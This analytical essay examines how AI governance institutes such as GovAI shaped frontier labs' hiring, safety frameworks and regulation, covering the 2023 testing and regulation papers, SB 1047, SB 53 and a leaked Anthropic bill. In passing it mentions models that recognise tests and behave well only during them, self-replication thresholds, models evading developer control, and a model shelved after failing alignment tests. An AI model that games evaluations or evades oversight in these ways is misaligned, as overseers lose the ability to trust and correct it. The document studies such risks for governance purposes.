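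The estimate leaves out GovAI's permanent staff, anyone who was a fellow before 2022, such as Cullen O'Keefe, and everyone from FHI, CSET and the other centres. The known cases from these groups add only a handful of people. A bigger gap is people who work in government before joining one of the companies, since the 60% figure describes fellows only a year after their fellowship.

Better numbers probably exist already. GovAI could publish a single figure from its alumni database without naming anyone. Clay shares his list with people who ask and explain why they want it, and he offered to look at the labs again. He says the data could answer which fellowships lead to which labs, and sorting 118 profiles by employer and team would not take long. Funders would presumably like to know too, since one commenter on the post, a grantmaker, had found fellowship programmes puzzling to evaluate.

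### Hires from government and politics

Labs also recruit policy staff from many other places, and their recruits from the Biden administration are much better documented. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks moves between government and industry, lists former senior Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) began on 3 August with 98 names. Nine days later the total had passed 100, with 22 people at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

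Two labs together have 36 former senior officials from a single administration, four times the middle estimate for GovAI's fellows at all three labs. The comparison is rough. The tracker includes people in any job, and some seem to handle government business more than policy. Joel Meyer, for example, worked on AI at the Department of Homeland Security and now heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. But the tracker covers only senior people the group found through targeted searches, so it must miss some officials and all junior staff.

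The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of high office, which gives it a reason to define the AI industry broadly. A broad definition would affect the overall total more than the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are AI companies under any definition.

Some people could also be both institute alumni and former officials. Several of CSET's early staff went into the White House and other parts of government. If one of them later joined a lab, it would be hard to say which job got them hired.

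The tracker lists no Trump officials, but the labs hire them too. Anthropic appointed at least two in 2026, one to its board and one to lead its computing power strategy, and OpenAI hired at least three, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney.

Other recruits come from party politics and large companies. In September 2026 OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Jessica Schumer had been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then ran Amazon's policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives. Thomas MacLellan had spent more than twenty years in policy and cybersecurity, some of them at the National Governors Association.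 Axios mentioned no governance institute in describing their careers. A company that wants similar laws passed in several large states needs people who already know the legislators there, and a GovAI fellowship doesn't provide those contacts.

### Whether the institutes' share has fallen

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's global affairs team, which deals with governments, had three members. By 2024 it had 35 and planned to reach 50 by the end of that year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, its Washington office had 12 policy staff, far fewer than Meta or Amazon had, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration*.

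In early 2023 OpenAI also employed Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, so it had about as many known alumni of FHI and GovAI as people on its global affairs team. However, these three mostly did governance research and may not have been on that team.

Institute alumni very likely make up a smaller share of OpenAI's policy staff than they did between 2018 and 2022, even if their number has grown. If OpenAI met its target, the team grew about seventeenfold in two years. GovAI's yearly intake only tripled between 2022 and 2024, and those fellows went to many employers. All three known alumni had left OpenAI by the end of 2024.

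Anthropic seems to be going the same way. In March 2026 it was tripling its policy team and opening a permanent office in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). Its federal affairs staff included registered lobbyists from both parties. No comparable figures are available for DeepMind, whose dealings with governments are harder to separate from Google's.

The argument is much weaker for governance and frontier-risk teams, because the labs don't publish how big those teams are. A GovAI fellowship prepares people most directly for jobs on these teams, and people from the institutes could still fill as large a share of those jobs as before, even if their share of lobbying jobs has fallen.

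A count could easily miss people like Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. He was one of the first recruits to the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's new research arm, which studies the effects of AI on society and the economy. In 2023 he spoke to a US Senate forum about AI and jobs, and GovAI listed his testimony among its own policy work that year. He doesn't appear in any count of fellows, and whether he came through a feeder depends on the terms of his work with GovAI.

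### Seniority

A junior analyst and the head of a team each add one to a headcount, but the head chooses what the team works on, hires its other members and talks to the executives. If most of the influence lies with team heads, the number of former fellows at a lab matters less than who holds a few senior posts.

OpenAI's appointment of Dean Ball in June 2026 is a good example. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that OpenAI approached him about the job. His team, Strategic Futures, is small and reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. It works on catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, AI's effects on jobs, and the labs' relations with governments. It also works with Preparedness, OpenAI's frontier-risk team.

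Brundage and Leung used to do much of this work at OpenAI. The company chose Ball, who came from the White House and think tanks, to lead its newest team in the area. Kwon told Axios that he expected Ball to disagree with the company at times and thought it would benefit from that.

Ball also said that his recruits would not need expertise in AI policy, because he wanted people from a wide range of disciplines. That makes a GovAI fellowship less of an advantage there than it would have been on OpenAI's policy team in 2019. But his network and GovAI's overlap somewhat, since he is still a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that hired from GovAI's 2025 class.

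Ball thinks that the labs will shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and that most people underestimate how much their internal rules will matter. If he's right, one person with a say in those rules could have more influence than a dozen lobbyists. Junior staff still have some influence, because whoever writes the first draft of a safety framework or a risk report decides what the executives argue about. But that requires a manager who takes the draft seriously, which again depends on who holds the senior posts.

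Of the eight people whose careers are best documented, only Dafoe is known to run governance work at a lab today. Anne le Roux, formerly of GovAI, was chief of staff to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, in 2024. Anthropic's new head of public policy, Sarah Heck, reports to Amodei. A count of governance staff would leave le Roux out, though a chief of staff can influence which papers and people reach an executive.

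## Whether lab policy positions follow institute research

Even a few dozen people could matter a great deal if the labs based their policies on the institutes' research. Three ideas from 2023 make a good test of whether they did: that governments should regulate the most capable models, or "frontier AI", as a separate class; that developers should test these models for dangerous capabilities; and that developers should publish safety frameworks.

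By mid-2024 all three labs were running such tests and had published a safety framework. But lab staff had helped write the research, so it is hard to tell whether the labs were following the institutes or the institutes were following the labs.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made the case for testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to check whether a new model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to. By extreme harm they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including hacking, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and recognising when a test is under way.

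They also described how the tests would fit into a model's development. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models for warning signs. During the run, it repeats the tests at regular intervals and pauses or changes the training if the results are worrying. Before release, it writes a risk assessment that outsiders can check. It keeps testing after release because users discover abilities that the developer missed.

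Shevlane and colleagues didn't think testing would be enough. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, and a developer might trust a good result too much.

Some of this was already happening. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, to see whether they could spread copies of themselves. OpenAI's testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. In February 2023 Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, had organised a one-day workshop on dangerous capabilities with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux, who moved from GovAI to Anthropic at about that time. So the paper set out and extended a practice that two labs had begun, and the people planning it at different companies knew each other.

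### Safety frameworks

Shevlane and colleagues also told developers to write internal policies for running these tests, reporting the results and responding to them, which is roughly what a safety framework is. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

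Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at DeepMind, including the lead author, Toby Shevlane, and Allan Dafoe, while only one worked at Anthropic. Anthropic published a framework four months after the paper, and DeepMind took a year. This suggests that writing the paper did not lead to the policy, though company size may explain some of the difference, since a small firm can agree on a policy faster than a division of Google can.

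ARC Evals probably influenced Anthropic more directly than any governance institute did. In spring 2023 it was already developing a standard on dangerous capability tests for leading AI companies, and Anthropic thanked it for helping with the scaling policy. Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, used to work at OpenAI and co-wrote the May paper. Technical testers therefore contributed as much to the idea of a safety framework as political scientists and lawyers did.

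### Regulating frontier models

In July 2023 the argument moved from companies to governments. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why ordinary rules about how people use AI would not be enough:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and the developer may not notice them.
- Once a model is widely available, it is hard to stop people from misusing it.
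- Capabilities spread quickly, because others copy or steal a model, or build a similar one.

They proposed that governments help develop safety standards, require developers to tell regulators what they are building, and make sure developers meet the standards. They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough. For enforcement, they considered giving a regulator the power to punish violations and requiring licences to release, and possibly even to develop, the most capable models.

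They defended requiring a licence to develop a model on the grounds that people could steal it before its release, and that a company might never release it but use it internally in ways that still affected the world. The requirement may sound extreme, since nobody needs permission to write software, but they compared it to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous germs, which are also dangerous before there is a product to sell.

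OpenAI published *Frontier AI regulation* on its website on 6 July 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency seven weeks earlier, on 16 May. Two of the paper's main authors worked on policy at OpenAI, so Altman may have got the idea from them, or they may have been working out the details of a position the company already held.

Anthropic took a different view. None of its staff co-wrote the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, although they thanked its co-founder Jack Clark for comments. Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. He had also co-written the May paper on testing, so within about a month he accepted one of the field's main proposals and rejected another.

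Governments picked up the term "frontier" quickly. Anderljung and Korinek later wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that their earlier paper had introduced it for highly capable models that might be dangerous, though Shevlane and colleagues had used it for much the same models in May. Later in July, seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. In November, 28 governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models. The paper appeared too soon before these events to have caused them on its own, but they show how close its authors were to the officials' thinking.

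### Who wrote the two papers

| Employer at the time | *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, with a second affiliation or contract at OpenAI | 0 | 2 |
| GovAI | 2 | 4 |
| CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2 | 2 |
| Others | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 24 |

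Lab staff were 13 of the first paper's 21 authors and a minority on the second. The "others" on the second paper include a Microsoft executive, a researcher from the AI company Cohere's research arm, and two lawyers from a large Washington firm. Seven people co-wrote both papers, which have 38 different authors in total.

Counting authors by employer understates the institutes' contribution. At least four of the five full lab employees on the regulation paper had earlier worked at FHI or GovAI: Joslyn Barnhart, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. The paper lists Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Leung and O'Keefe of OpenAI, as having done the most to write it and set its direction. The testing paper's first author was a former GovAI researcher, and its last author was GovAI's founder.

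This is the best evidence that the job moves affected what the labs published. People trained in the same small group were writing at both the labs and the institutes, which made it much easier to publish a joint proposal. It is weaker evidence about what the labs wanted, because Anderljung and colleagues stated that an author might not agree with everything in the paper and that no author's employer was endorsing it.

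### The survey of 51 experts

GovAI also tried to measure how far experts agreed. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 people whether labs should follow each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five worked at labs (a category that included Microsoft and Meta), 13 in academia, and 13 at think tanks and other non-profits. Some belonged to more than one group.

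Respondents agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85% of them supported a given practice and fewer than 5% opposed it. Seven practices had the support of 98%, which means all but one of the 51:

- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
- hiring outsiders to attack a model and find its flaws, known as red teaming
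- restricting how people can use powerful models
- monitoring how people do use them
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

The result is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that the list probably leaned towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at DeepMind, and 11 had written at least one of the two papers on testing and regulation. Two more worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. When respondents said whether labs should test for dangerous capabilities, some were judging a proposal from their own papers.

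The statements were also easy to accept. Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what labs were already doing or planning, and left out details such as when a practice should start and how much it might cost. They suspected that this abstract wording increased agreement.

Nevertheless, two months later Anderljung and colleagues cited the survey's 98% figures several times in the regulation paper as independent support. Anderljung and one co-author, Jonas Schuett, had also run the survey.

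Lab staff supported the practices more strongly overall than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from -2 to 2. But they were less supportive of telling a government before releasing a powerful model, which they scored at 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5 and non-profit staff 1.0. They were also less supportive than others of pausing development after a dangerous result. With so few respondents, these gaps on single questions could be chance, but they fit a pattern that became clearer later, in which labs welcomed safety work that they would control and were more reluctant to give governments a part in their decisions.

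None of the survey's statements were about licensing or any other law, so the survey can't show that experts supported the more controversial half of the regulation paper.

### Jeremy Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, reviewed the regulation paper before its release, when he was looking for ways it might go wrong. Four days after it came out, he published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which argued that rules of this kind could make the world more dangerous.

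He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A company could therefore meet a strict safety standard only by withholding the model itself and letting people use it through a restricted service. But the company's own employees would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, those employees would too, and everyone else who wanted power would try to join them or steal from them.

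Licensing would make this worse, because a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the leading companies'. The licensing board would be an obvious target for capture, and Howard thought it might become the most powerful body in the world. He preferred to regulate risky uses, such as medical ones, to require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to keep models open so that more people could find their flaws.

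Howard also pointed out that many of the authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations that those companies' investors funded. The claim about ties to OpenAI and Google is fair, since seven of the 24 worked for OpenAI or DeepMind in some capacity. He added that Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, had since joined OpenAI. Howard thought the report's humble advice to consult widely had given way to centralisation and control.

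Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of this in advance. They wrote that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that regulation could strengthen incumbents even if officials were expert. Rules based on the industry's knowledge, they warned, might favour the industry. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs with the companies they had overseen. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 would probably be too burdensome. Six months later Anderljung and Korinek still supported licensing and still expected regulation to make the market more concentrated.

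So both sides agreed that licensing would have this drawback but disagreed about whether it was worth accepting. Howard is persuasive about the difference in power between people who have the full model and people who don't. He made the same point in 2026 about Anthropic's use of its best model for its own research, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. His claim that only using a model can cause harm, not developing it, is less persuasive, because the company that built the model, or anyone who stole it, could use it before any rule about public use applied.

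By the time of the Bletchley summit, many people suspected that safety rules serve incumbents. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out in response that some of the leading companies' challengers also wanted government to act. OpenAI's later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the idea that licensing was a long-term plan to keep out rivals. In May 2025, Altman told senators that it would be disastrous if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. OpenAI was far larger by then and had more to gain from a barrier to entry, but it also had more to lose if a regulator refused approval.

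### From papers to law

The first big legal step was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested using the amount of computing power used to train a model as an initial test for which models to cover. The order did this by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than anyone had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above a similar threshold, set ten times lower.

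GovAI was most directly involved in lawmaking through the EU's Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who later joined Anthropic, was a vice-chair of the one on technical safeguards.

The code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities, set risk levels in advance and report serious incidents. All three labs signed the code. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the law, so a signature doesn't prove that the company agrees with every clause.

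Anderljung's role makes it likely that GovAI's ideas reached the code, but some of his colleagues had other loyalties. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired his group. In 2023, Howard had quoted her arguing that chief executives should be kept away from AI regulation. Her selection to help write the code suggests that it did not reflect only what the labs wanted.

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

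By then, governance researchers had been recommending such duties for some time. For instance, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) put risk assessments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, first among the things governments could require of frontier developers. But neither state requires a licence. The American laws included the parts of the 2023 proposals that the labs had already adopted voluntarily, and mostly made them compulsory and public.

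### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a stronger California bill, had failed a year earlier. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers whose violations had caused, or were about to cause, serious harm.

The labs disagreed about California's SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should make such rules, and Google objected too. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the provision letting the state act before any harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

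Some people who had co-written work on testing with lab staff later disagreed with the labs about the bill. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper, supported it. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that paper while at OpenAI and, after leaving, criticised the company for opposing the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it, so a lab's official position can be a poor guide to what its own experts think.

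Some people outside the companies also opposed SB 1047. Dean Ball, then an independent commentator and now at OpenAI, was against the bill but supports SB 53, according to Wiblin. Ball worried that early rules are hard to undo and could bring about the outcomes he wanted to avoid. A researcher with no stake in a lab could reasonably have agreed with him.

### Federal override of state laws

Once states had passed laws, companies had a reason to want preemption, meaning a single national rule that would replace the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's provisions on transparency, audits and preemption.

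The draft would have blocked state laws for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states could build on into a maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI took a more mixed view. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he called the draft bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. Narrowing one part of the bill would resolve his objection, so he wanted Congress to make that change and pass it.

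Anthropic's public position that month was close to his. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. This could suggest that at least one lab and the governance researchers still wanted roughly the same thing.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

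That became harder to believe on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

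*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which independent evaluators would examine the labs and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove the danger in court.

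In one important respect, this reverses what GovAI's researchers had recommended. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in 2024 that for the riskiest systems, companies should have to show a regulator that their models are safe enough. They rejected a system that would block only models the regulator had proved unsafe, because the stakes are high and the industry knows far more than the regulator. Anthropic's draft would have created a system very like the one they rejected.

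Luca Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk shows why the burden of proof matters. His hypothetical AI would cause an expected 12,000 extra deaths a year, 240 times the bill's threshold of 50, but there would still be a 99% chance of no such epidemic in any given year. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the risk was not "imminent", and a court might agree. But if the company had to prove its model safe, the same estimate would be a strong reason to refuse permission.

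Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as having to defend itself despite its reputation for promoting safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that the company's business interests had won. His criticism, among the sharpest, appeared in Transformer, which is funded by Coefficient Giving, part of the network that critics accuse of favouring Anthropic.

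Anthropic said the bill contained the same proposals it had been making publicly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had asked to see those ideas in legal language, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but isn't satisfied by it. He argues that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept, and that they will treat that as the starting point for negotiation.

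Stanciuc reported that Anthropic admitted the part of the draft that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft had one advantage over California's law, since it would have required outside evaluation, one of the seven practices with 98% support in GovAI's survey. But an evaluator's warning is much less useful if the government can't act on it in time.

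### Three explanations for the agreement

The published evidence does not show that the labs adopted any of the three ideas from the institutes. To show that, an institute would need to have published an idea first, without lab authors, and a lab would need to have changed its position afterwards. Two labs had allowed outside tests for dangerous capabilities before the testing paper appeared, Altman asked for licensing before the regulation paper appeared, and Anthropic's framework drew on a testing organisation. An unpublished memo or conversation could have come even earlier, but there is no public record of one.

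The evidence that labs and institutes developed the ideas together is much better, at least for 2023. They shared authors, workshops and survey respondents, and many of the lab authors had come from GovAI. Haas's theory predicts this of an epistemic community. Joint work explains where the proposals came from, but not why a lab later supported one and dropped another from the same paper.

The labs' choice of which ideas to adopt explains that better. They kept safety frameworks and testing, which they run themselves and which reassure customers and governments. OpenAI gave up on licensing, and Anthropic never supported it. None of the three labs is known to have signed a windfall clause, GovAI's older proposal for sharing profits. OpenAI had O'Keefe and Leung on its staff, who had both worked on the proposal, but that was not enough to get the company to adopt it.

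Selection doesn't explain everything either. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, and a company concerned only with its own freedom would have preferred no law. Some ideas may also have lasted because they were better. Someone with no financial stake in a lab could reasonably favour safety frameworks and oppose licensing, as Ball did when he supported SB 53.

The people who decide what the labs ask governments for also seem mostly to have come from outside the institutes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's case against SB 1047, and Anthropic's federal affairs team defended the leaked bill. Former GovAI staff helped write the proposals the labs could choose from, but there is little sign that they decided which ones the labs would support in Sacramento or Washington.

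## Whether the researchers who moved changed what labs did

A former institute researcher can hold a senior title at a lab without changing what the lab does. Judging their influence requires knowing what the lab decided, who from the institutes took part, and what the lab would probably have done without them. The last is always uncertain, but comparing labs gives a rough guide. If another lab with few or no GovAI alumni did the same thing at about the same time, alumni probably weren't the main reason the first lab did it.

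### Outside testers and system cards at OpenAI

Miles Brundage led two teams at OpenAI, first Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. When he left in October 2024, he said they had changed how the company released models by starting its external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards. In a system card, OpenAI explains what risks it found in a model, how it tested for them and what it did about them.

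These claims come from his farewell post, and people leaving a job tend to speak well of their teams. But he thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, among others, for comments on a draft, and they would probably have objected to a false claim about their company. He had managed dozens of people over the years, so FHI alumni were not solely responsible for what the teams achieved.

The Financial Times (2023) interviewed some of the outsiders who tested GPT-4. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on it over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. The arrangement was cheap for OpenAI and left the company free to release the model whatever the testers thought.

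The interviewees were particularly worried about plug-ins, which connect a model to outside sources of information. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, pointed out that GPT-4 had stopped learning, but thought it could become very powerful with access to the internet. OpenAI launched plug-ins anyway, and said it had tested them first.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also described asking forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the effect. Their advice reached the people planning the launch, but OpenAI did not wait another six months after the eight it had already spent on safety work. A delay would probably have hurt the company more than quieter publicity.

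OpenAI would probably have adopted similar practices without Brundage. Software companies had paid outsiders to attack their products for years, and AI researchers had already proposed standard documents describing a model's uses and limits. Anthropic let ARC Evals test Claude before its wider release, at about the time OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. Brundage's teams likely made OpenAI start earlier and go into more detail.

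That still matters because other companies can copy a system card once one exists. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund treat system cards as normal practice in 2026 and judge a newer kind of report by what it adds to those cards.

### Brundage's advice on readiness

In his last job at OpenAI, Brundage advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready to handle much more capable AI. Few people from the institutes have had better access to a lab's leaders. When he left, he concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either.

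He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He thought the second would depend on the company's safety culture and on how regulation changed its incentives, among other things. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about what the company lacked. He left partly because he had done much of what he set out to do there.

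So his advice reached the right people, and by his account they agreed with the basic diagnosis, but substantial gaps remained. Perhaps the advice had little effect, or perhaps OpenAI was improving from a low starting point and nobody could have closed the gaps so quickly. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what he recommended and what the company did about it.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to hand some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. Much of the AGI Readiness team's work could therefore continue.

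### The other departures from OpenAI

Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe left OpenAI before Brundage did. Their departures don't show that they failed to influence the company. Leung may even have influenced OpenAI more from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the company's models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who isn't among the known alumni of FHI or GovAI, changed one OpenAI practice by resigning and speaking publicly rather than by advising the leadership. In 2024 he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity. His refusal helped bring the agreements to public attention, and OpenAI dropped them that May.

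In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in alignment tests. Brundage, Leung and O'Keefe had already left, so they can't have taken part in the decision as employees. They may have helped to create the habit of testing before release, but crediting them with this decision would require evidence connecting their work to the tests or to the people who acted on the results.

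### Toner and McCauley on OpenAI's board

Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had far more formal power at OpenAI than Brundage did, because they sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company. Both also served with Allan Dafoe on the advisory board that GovAI created in 2021. Neither had left an institute for a staff job at a lab, but their case is a useful test of how much formal power can achieve.

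In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner and McCauley, voted to remove Altman as chief executive. A majority required four votes, so he would have kept his job if either Toner or McCauley had voted against removing him.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make employees stay without him. The following May, Toner and McCauley argued publicly that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves when profits are at stake.

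Helen Toner's and Tasha McCauley's ties to GovAI don't show that it influenced their votes to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. GovAI was on good enough terms with Altman to plan a seminar with him for spring 2022. It now lists Toner and McCauley on its board of directors.

### Dafoe and DeepMind's safety framework

In July 2024 Dafoe described his job at DeepMind as overseeing work on dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols, as well as strategy, policy and governance for frontier AI. A team with those responsibilities helps decide what the company measures before anyone argues about a particular release.

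His name is on the announcement of DeepMind's first safety framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described how it would work:

- Researchers study how a model could cause severe harm, and identify the least capable model that could play a part in it. DeepMind calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level.
- The company tests its models often enough to get a warning before one reaches a threshold.
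- When a model sets off a warning, the company applies a plan to stop people from stealing or misusing it.

The first thresholds covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research itself. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could obtain money or other resources by itself and use them to keep extra copies of itself running on rented computers. DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods, grew sixfold.

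DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work. It had already built a set of tests, mainly for AI agents, and tried them on the company's models. It also looked for ways to estimate how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, and asked expert forecasters to predict future capabilities. This put into practice much of what Toby Shevlane, Dafoe and their colleagues had proposed in their 2023 paper on testing.

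Google DeepMind has published three further versions since then.

| Version | Date | Main changes | GovAI alumni credited in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Thresholds, early-warning tests and plans for responding | Dafoe, as co-author |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Internal approval before general release; recommended security levels; first measures against deceptive models | Joslyn Barnhart, as one of five developers; Dafoe, as one of nine leaders |
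| 3.0 | September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews of some models that only staff use | None |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Lower thresholds for less extreme harm; tighter security | None |

The second version added approval before release, the provision that matters most for the question of influence. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, staff must write a safety case, a checkable argument that they have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body then reviews it, and the company makes the model generally available only if that body approves.

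Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits Barnhart, Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm and Rohin Shah with developing the update, and lists Dafoe, Demis Hassabis and several Google executives among the leaders. This is the best-documented case of GovAI alumni changing a lab's rules, since the company itself credited two of them with work on a document that introduced a new condition for releasing a model.

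Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) signed the next announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and Dafoe's name doesn't appear on it. That doesn't mean he had lost influence, because the signatories were three senior people and the post lacks a longer list of contributors like the one in February. He has also had a more senior title since then.

DeepMind would almost certainly have published a safety framework without the GovAI alumni. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one, and Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that they were following an approach others had started. The alumni more likely affected the framework's contents, especially the tests that Shevlane and Dafoe had argued for. But they shared that work with technical staff such as Shah, and someone else at DeepMind might have designed similar tests.

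### How far the framework binds DeepMind

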